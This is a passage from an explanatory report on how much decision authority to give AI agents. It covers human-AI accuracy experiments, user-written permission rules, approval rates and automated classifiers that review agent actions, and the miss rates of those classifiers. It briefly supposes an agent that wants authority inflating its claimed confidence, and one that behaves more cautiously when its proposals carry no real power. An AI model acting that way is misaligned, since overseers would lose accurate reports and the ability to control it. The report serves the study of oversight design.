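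The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys. If a message conveys 70%, people must be equally accurate whether the AI's figure is exactly 70% or equally likely to be 50% or 90%. This assumption lets the designer measure *V* under one policy and use it to predict the results of untried policies.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the probability given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They could search the web, but GPT-4o had no internet access in this test. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning $20.

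People answered 73.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. However, people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's figure was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI.

Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so people must have given the AI's figures too little weight. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its figure was 50%, but this barely reduced the accuracy of their own evidence.

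In the second stage, about 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Accuracy in the first two rows includes the AI's decisions.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its figures on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its individual figures | 74.8% | 74.7% |
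| People decide every case and see the AI's figures | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI's individual figures | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the others to people. Showing people the AI's figures on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The best statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's figures would have been right 75.3% of the time, so a better way of combining them could have added little.

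The best policy also reduced the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Counting the cost of that time would leave fewer cases to people. Suppose an error costs £4 and a person who earns £20 an hour takes 47 seconds to decide, which costs 26p. When the AI's figure is 50%, the person is 12 percentage points more accurate, which is worth 48p. When it is 57%, people are right 64% of the time, so their advantage is worth only 28p, 2p more than their time costs.

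Human help improves accuracy less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of the statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people had to decide every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

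These results for the newer model are predictions based on how the 2024 participants behaved. They probably understate its accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

The method doesn't work for an AI that has its own aims. The AI in the experiment makes calibrated predictions and gains nothing when people believe it. An agent that wanted authority would have a reason to claim more than 69% confidence, because the rule would then let it decide. The designer could recalibrate its claims against past results, but if it claimed 95% confidence in everything, every case would get the same recalibrated figure and the designer couldn't use it to choose which decisions to authorise.

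A rule based on confidence would fail for the refund agent even if the agent reported its confidence accurately. The agent can identify the right refund for every claim but pays more, so the rule would authorise it to decide them all. The experiment also didn't test authority subject to override. It compared final authority with advice, and no reviewer could reverse the AI's decisions.

### Letting users write the rules

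Most people who use a personal agent can't run an experiment to find out which decisions to give it, but they could write standing rules for different kinds of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared such rules with approval for every action and with automated review.

The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The task required 11 of the 18 actions the agent proposed, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions, went beyond the task.

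One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval for every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
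| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In all three groups, most of the actions that the task required went ahead. Of the actions that the task did not require, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than the group asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the group with automated review, after statistical adjustment. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

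Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide those cases one by one. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 were covered by "allow" rules. The experiment can't show why these participants approved more readily. They still reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

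The usefulness of a firm rule depended on how well its category separated wanted from unwanted actions. The task never required private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts to access it without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. The other three categories mixed required and unnecessary actions, and "never" rules in those categories blocked 11 required actions in total.

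Asking a person removed much of the protection that the automated reviewer could have provided. The reviewer sent participants all seven actions that went beyond the task, and they approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything it sent them would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required.

Users won't necessarily object to an action that goes beyond the task. Nearly everyone who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. But participants in the group with rules also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said, before the simulation, the agent should never take.

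The participants had nothing real to lose. Yan also added some people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, though the results were similar without them.

Applying such rules to real software requires sorting actions into categories. Yan built a classifier that does this from the descriptions of an agent's tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have allowed.

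### What developers' approval figures measure

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Anthropic earlier reported 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may examine plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

Like an override rate, an approval rate can't show by itself whether users are paying attention. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

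Anthropic tested attention more directly by showing each of 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command in place of a normal prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after at least 50 prompts. The company's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through.

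These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose real work. The company also published the results to justify making automated review the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

If the retailer's reviewer had a detection rate of only 13.6%, far fewer claims would be worth authorising. With the best tolerance for each class, the margins would be 0.079 for late parcels, 0.047 for damaged goods and −0.016 for poor service, so only late parcels would exceed an authorisation cost of 0.05. A retailer should therefore measure its reviewer's detection rate before deciding which classes to authorise.

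Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. A model graded the harm. Users could choose the mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did in each.

OpenAI's figures instead count how many actions need review and how many of those are approved. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that may act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, while a separate AI agent reviews any action it proposes to take outside. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven.

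The reviewer's approval rate of 99.1% comes from OpenAI's internal use of the system. It measures how rarely the reviewer blocks the agent, not how often human users approve actions. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases, because they considered dangerous situations too rare in ordinary use. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of the cases in which the agent was overeager.

### Widening authority as a record builds up

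In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users, the share of sessions without step-by-step approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study, attributes the change partly to growing trust. It adds that some users may be changing the default settings to match their preferences as they learn what the agent can do. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session. The figures therefore show how much authority experienced users give the agent, but not whether its performance justifies that authority.

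A retailer could widen the agent's authority one class at a time. In Azevedo's model, which he tested in simulations, the agent's record in a class limits how much of that class it may handle. The model also gives old evidence less weight. In one example, ten new observations arrive for every two that become out of date. If a class without a record starts at zero, an agent that is right 80% of the time then scores only 66.7%.

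Replacing the model behind its agent gives a retailer another reason to discount old evidence. Even if the new model is more capable, it needn't get more authority. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has instead of treating it as an inevitable result of capability.

Trying an agent on a new class can be worthwhile even if the class would fail the authorisation condition on average. Suppose the agent's bias in the new class is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the reviewer uses fresh review. After the authorisation cost, the retailer gains £1.13 a claim if the bias is 0.1 and loses £3.77 if it is 0.5, so a trial of 100 claims costs £132 on average. The retailer then has an even chance of gaining £1.13 on every later claim, and the expected gain covers the cost of the trial after about 234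 more claims.

The trial must measure the agent's own decisions, not the results after review. Azevedo calls confusing the two "masking". If an agent is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, 90% of the final results are correct. A retailer that judged the agent by those results would give it too much authority.

In the refund example, fresh review cuts the average overpayment on damaged goods from 0.3 to 0.153. If an agent had a bias of 0.153 without review, giving it final authority would be worthwhile at a cost of 0.05. But if the retailer dismissed the reviewer on that basis, the average overpayment would return to 0.3. The retailer would then lose 0.09 per claim, which is more than it would lose by keeping the decision itself.

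A tolerance can mislead the retailer even if the retailer looks only at the agent's own decisions. An agent with a bias of 0.3 that faces a tolerance of 0.09 will build a long record of overpaying by only 0.09. If the retailer removed the reviewer because of this record, the agent would overpay by 0.3. The record is good evidence for authorising more claims of the same kind under the same rule, but not for relaxing the rule.

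Another objection to relying on a record is that success on easy cases is weak evidence of success on hard ones. Suppose an agent settles 1,000 claims without a mistake, but only 20 of them were hard. The retailer can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 0.3%, but for hard claims it can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%. If mistakes on hard claims are much more expensive, the overall record could make authorising the agent look safe when it is a bad decision.

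Developers have this problem with their own tests. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions but had only 52 real examples of an agent going dangerously beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of these. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised, for example because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

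A retailer can widen the gap by how it divides the work. If the agent settles only easy claims and staff settle the rest, the agent's record on hard claims never grows. Azevedo also warns that a designer who can choose which tasks to delegate may find it cheapest to meet a quality target by delegating only the few that the agent already does well. A requirement to cover a minimum share of the valuable work prevents this, but the agent still needs to qualify for that work.

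The retailer can learn how the agent would handle hard claims without authorising it to settle them. It can ask the agent to propose a refund for each one, let staff decide without seeing the proposal, and then compare the two. This takes staff time but gives the agent no power to do harm. However, an agent that knows its proposals won't take effect may be more restrained than it would be with real authority.

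Checking the right claims saves far more time than checking more claims. To be 95% confident that the agent is wrong on fewer than 1% of hard claims, the retailer needs to see it handle 299 of them without a mistake. If 20 of its 1,000 daily claims are hard, a reviewer who reads 50 at random will see about one hard claim a day and need almost ten months to reach 299. If she reads all 20 hard claims each day, she will need 15 days.
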